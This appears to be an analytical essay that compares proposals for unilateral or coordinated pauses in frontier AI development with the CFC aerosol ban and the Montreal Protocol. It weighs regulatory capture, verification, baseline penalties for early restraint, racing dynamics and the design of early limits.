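In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits, one for each generation, would delay that point by 84 days, or by less if anything else advances while the company waits. Amodei calls the wait a first small step, much as the EPA described its proposed production freeze in 1980. The EPA's next steps failed because an election changed the government, not because the first one had satisfied everyone.

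Public opinion gives some reason to doubt that a narrow limit on AI would reassure people. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer josefely, cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Americans worry about AI for many reasons, including lost jobs, cyberattacks, inequality and data centers' electricity use. Someone who gave up CFC sprays could believe that this solved the whole ozone problem, but a person worried about losing a job would not feel safer because Anthropic had waited two weeks before starting its next round of research.

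Unilateral restraint may make officials easier to reassure. In the early 1980s, regulators were reassured by flat CFC production even though CFCs were still accumulating in the atmosphere. AI regulators could make a similar mistake if they tracked the number of model releases or the size of training runs while companies learned to build better models with the same computing power.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal for an international halt, advises governments against starting with smaller steps. It argues that the situation is already out of control and may not become clearer in time to act. This argument rests on urgency, so it would hold even if small steps did nothing to calm the public.

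### Whether narrow tools can replace general models

Hydrocarbons replaced CFCs in spray cans because they did the same job for less money. A narrow AI tool that predicts the shape of a protein or reads an X-ray can also do its job as well as a general model, or better. But much of the value of a general model is that it can write software, summarize a contract and attempt tasks nobody planned for, and a collection of narrow tools does not offer that range. Some uses of general AI therefore resemble spray cans, which had a good alternative to CFCs, but the most valuable ones look more like refrigeration in 1980, which did not yet have one.

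Existing general models may be the better substitute. Under the hardwired pause, people could keep using approved models, so they would lose only future improvements. But if only one company or country stopped, that loss would grow with every better model its rivals released. A company that stopped would also give up sales of its next model, whereas firms that filled spray cans saved money by switching from CFCs.

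*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and economic arrangements that addressed fairness. The condition about alternative technologies is weaker than it sounds, since the main new refrigerant was not yet on sale when governments signed.

The technology AI lacks is perhaps a reliable way to understand and control a more capable model, rather than another product. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company could go further only if it made progress on this, so one that wanted to build stronger models would have to invest in it. CFC makers worked on new refrigerants mainly while they expected limits on the old ones. If AI companies respond the same way, a limit they all expect will produce more of this research than one company's voluntary pause. The comparison is imperfect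 because AI companies already have a commercial reason to make their models reliable, while DuPont could sell almost none of its expensive substitutes without regulation.

The technology for verifying an AI agreement may be a closer parallel to the missing refrigerants. Governments are unlikely to promise limits they cannot verify, and nobody has much reason to pay for verification until governments want it. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to break this deadlock by supporting verification tools first.

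### Regulatory capture and the suspicion of DuPont

DuPont accepted a global limit after it came to expect strict American rules that would not bind its rivals. AI companies have similar reasons to prefer common limits. Anthropic recommends an industry-wide waiting period four to six times as long as its own. Häggström concludes that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will too.

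American AI companies have also faced some restrictions that did not apply to foreign rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined it. Both events came before the employees' letter, though this does not show they prompted it.

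More American rules may follow. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), and their leaders have called for an AI bill. The November lawsuit adds some pressure but is probably a weaker threat than the one DuPont faced in 1986. The environmental group that sued the EPA could rely on a specific law and the agency's own finding of danger. The groups suing the AI companies are using California's general unfair competition law and quoting the executives' own warnings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

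Critics suspect a commercial motive behind Amodei's plan. In his September essay, he acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

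European producers accused DuPont of having a finished substitute ready to sell and a commercial interest in the treaty. They were wrong about the substitute but right about the commercial interest. CFCs destroyed ozone whether or not DuPont stood to profit. Anthropic may also gain from the rules it proposes, but that would not settle whether they are needed.

One way to assess the charge is to compare each rule with what Anthropic already does. It already publishes safety tests and has agreed to outside evaluation, so a law requiring these would demand little extra from it and could burden smaller firms starting from nothing. The critics have a point here, and the proposal looks rather like the American request in 1983 that other countries copy a ban the United States already had. The longer waiting period is different, because Anthropic would have to slow down well beyond what it does now.

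Amodei has also rejected two favors that a company seeking protection would probably request. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. This makes the simplest version of the charge less convincing, but a leading company might still gain an advantage if everyone had to slow down together.

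The suspicion can do damage even if it is only partly justified. European officials became more cooperative in 1986, when the talks moved from sprays to limits that would also cost American firms money. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals, although Karpf reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's September essay.

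### Whether a later treaty would penalize an early pause

The Montreal Protocol's equal percentage cuts were harder for the United States because it had already given up CFC sprays. An AI agreement could penalize early restraint even more because the industry is growing so fast.

Suppose two companies each use 100 units of computing power to train new models. Company A then cuts its use to 60 while Company B expands to 140. A treaty that halved each company's current use would leave A with 30 units and B with 70. If the treaty instead set the limit at half of what each used in the year before A's cut, both would have 50. A company that expected limits based on current use would have good reason to expand before the talks.

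A complete stop to training would have a similar effect. Each company would keep the best model it had when the stop began, so one that had paused for a year would stay a year behind. A common capability limit like Pachocki's would disadvantage companies that had paused early less, because a company below the limit could still develop its models until they reached it.

A company or country that pauses early also can no longer offer that pause in exchange for others' restraint. In the laboratory test of this problem, an early commitment halved the share of pairs that reached agreement. But a small first step gives up little of this bargaining power. Anthropic can no longer offer its 14-day wait, but it could still offer the 46 to 76 more days needed to match Amodei's proposal for everyone. In 1987, the United States likewise still had other uses of CFCs to bargain with.

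The United States accepted the less favorable terms in 1987 without a recorded dispute over the baseline year. This is only somewhat encouraging for unilateral AI restraint, because the extra cost fell mainly on companies that made refrigerators, foams and electronics, and nobody thought it would change the balance of power between countries.

### Where the comparison fails

Each tonne of CFCs that American companies did not make reduced the eventual damage to the ozone layer, whatever other countries did. Supporters of an AI pause, by contrast, worry most that a single sufficiently powerful system could escape human control, in which case it would matter little which company built it.

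Suppose the leading company would build such a system in 12 months and its closest rival in 15. If the leader stopped for good and nothing else changed, the first such system would arrive three months later. By comparison, the aerosol ban removed up to 14 percent of world CFC production even though the large European producers did not follow.

The economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, thinks a pause by the leading AI companies could make matters worse. Monitoring a model carefully, or delaying it when something looks wrong, takes money and time. A company can do this only if it has a lead over its rivals, so if trailing companies caught up, they would push everyone into taking more risks. Alexander's case against SURA, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is similarly that without a global pause, the best remaining hope is for the most careful companies to be ahead,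 and telling them to stop would remove that hope.

The same objection applies to research that uses AI to look for weaknesses in the encryption that protects private data. A hostile government might find the same weakness on its own. In that case, American restraint would have protected no one and might have delayed a fix.

This reasoning is strongest where the same research reveals a danger and helps to remove it. It applies less well to research that makes models more capable in general, since that research does not necessarily produce ways to control them.

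Some of AI's harms resemble CFC emissions in that one company's restraint reduces them roughly in proportion, provided that its customers do not move to a competitor. For example, a company that trains fewer models uses less electricity, whatever its rivals do.

AI also confers military and economic power, which spray propellants never did. For the country as a whole, giving up CFC sprays probably cost nothing. A country that stopped developing AI could fall behind in weapons, intelligence and industry. Similarly, Fauchet writes that a company with stricter standards than its rivals "simply falls behind them". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a shared view among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single company can risk starting it.

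US controls on AI chip exports are one possible source of pressure on China, and Amodei wants to keep them while seeking cooperation on safety. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the treaty, because they could escape the restrictions by joining. Export controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no such reason to accept limits on AI.

Compliance with limits on AI would probably be harder to check than compliance with limits on CFCs. Only a few companies made CFCs, and governments could compare their production with trade records. Outsiders cannot tell from an AI company's products exactly which day its researchers started using a new model. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

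The hardwired pause would make AI more like the CFC case, because it limits chips, and few factories can make the most advanced ones. But Fithian and Holliday's group examines a world in which leaders already want to pause if they can be confident that others will. It does not explain how to bring leaders to that point, which is the question the argument about acting first starts from.

There is also less time to reach an agreement on AI. Nine and a half years passed between the aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol, and an argument about spray cans took up almost three of them. Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A policy that delayed an ozone treaty by three years but made it stronger might have been worthwhile. With AI, the same delay could make an agreement come too late to be useful.

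### The case for acting first anyway

Supporters of a unilateral pause give several answers to these objections. Häggström argues on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to avoid or delay it, without waiting for others. His argument does not depend on how rivals respond, so the ozone case neither supports nor undermines it. Decker's objection would still matter if he is right that a pause by the most careful companies makes disaster more likely.

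Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind staying ahead. He describes Alexander's fallback plan as functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want one country to dominate. In both, a group that considers itself good speeds up to get there before others. Buterin appeals to the rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and a race in which every company trusts only itself fails that test. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a pause by everyone was always his first choice and a pause among the most careful companies his second.

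Mowshowitz questions the claim that a pause would sacrifice the fallback plan, since companies that race also use up time that everyone needs for safety research. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could do harm but expects, though not with certainty, that reasonable ones would help even if no global pause followed. The ozone case mildly supports this view, because the American ban did not stop the United States from playing a leading role in the negotiations nine years later. However, a country that gives up one use of a chemical keeps far more influence than a company that leaves an industry.

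In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks an unreasonable version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's plan, a leading company stops research that makes its models more capable, invites others to do the same, and resumes training if they do not. It moves its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. A company acting alone can also define the pause to suit its own organization, which is easier than first negotiating a definition with everyone.

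This plan answers much of Decker's objection, because rivals could gain ground only during the pause. Its weak point is the decision to resume. Irving acknowledges that a company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how others were responding, which companies rarely do. For instance, a rival might announce its own pause but define it so loosely that nobody could tell whether it had followed the first company's lead.

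Amodei expects a leading company to influence others without stopping its own AI development. In what he calls a race to the top, Anthropic shows that a safety practice is workable, and job candidates and customers then press its competitors to copy it. The aerosol ban is a warning, because the largest European producers did not follow it even though alternatives were cheap and proven. Amodei's mechanism may work better for practices that attract employees than for delays that reduce sales.

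### Designing early restraint

Those who cite the ozone treaty as a model for AI usually do so cautiously. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, includes the Montreal Protocol among precedents showing that governments have done similar things before, though not that the proposal is ordinary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise treats precedent as evidence that governments can carry out a plan, but not that the plan will succeed. The aerosol ban supports a few modest conclusions about how to design early restraint, and they are subject to the same limitation.

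An early limit should cover the activity that is growing, but the aerosol ban left out the growing uses of CFCs. For AI, this favors limits on using new models for AI research over limits on public releases alone.

Restraint that has a time limit, or that depends on others acting too, would preserve some bargaining power. Theory and the laboratory evidence support this better than the history does, because the aerosol ban was permanent and nobody tried the alternative. Outsiders have to be able to check the condition. Embedded evaluators are therefore useful to a company even before any law requires them, since rivals could otherwise dismiss its pause as a pretense.

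*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the ozone treaties let countries withdraw after four years and that none ever has. Cheap substitutes gave them little reason to leave. A withdrawal clause might be more dangerous in an AI agreement, where countries could have more reason to leave.

Governments can most easily give credit for early restraint by committing to it in advance. They could announce that any future limits will use a fixed past year as the baseline, or will set one ceiling for everyone. Companies would then have less reason to expand before the talks and less to fear from pausing. The United States signed in 1987 without such credit, so credit is not essential, but a company or country that fears losing an arms race may be less willing to sign without it.

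A proposed rule should require something new of its proposer as well as of others. The European Community rejected an American proposal that would have required nothing new of the United States. An AI company that has already adopted outside evaluation should expect similar resistance if it proposes a law that requires only outside evaluation.

It also helps to have a framework for negotiating limits in place before a crisis. Governments already had the Vienna Convention when the ozone hole became news. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. If it takes a crisis to bring governments together, an early pause would be most valuable if companies and governments used the time to develop ways to verify an agreement.

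The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, treats restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risk (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). CFC cuts protected the ozone layer without any further action, whereas a pause in AI helps mainly through what people do with the time. Anthropic says its six-week delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.
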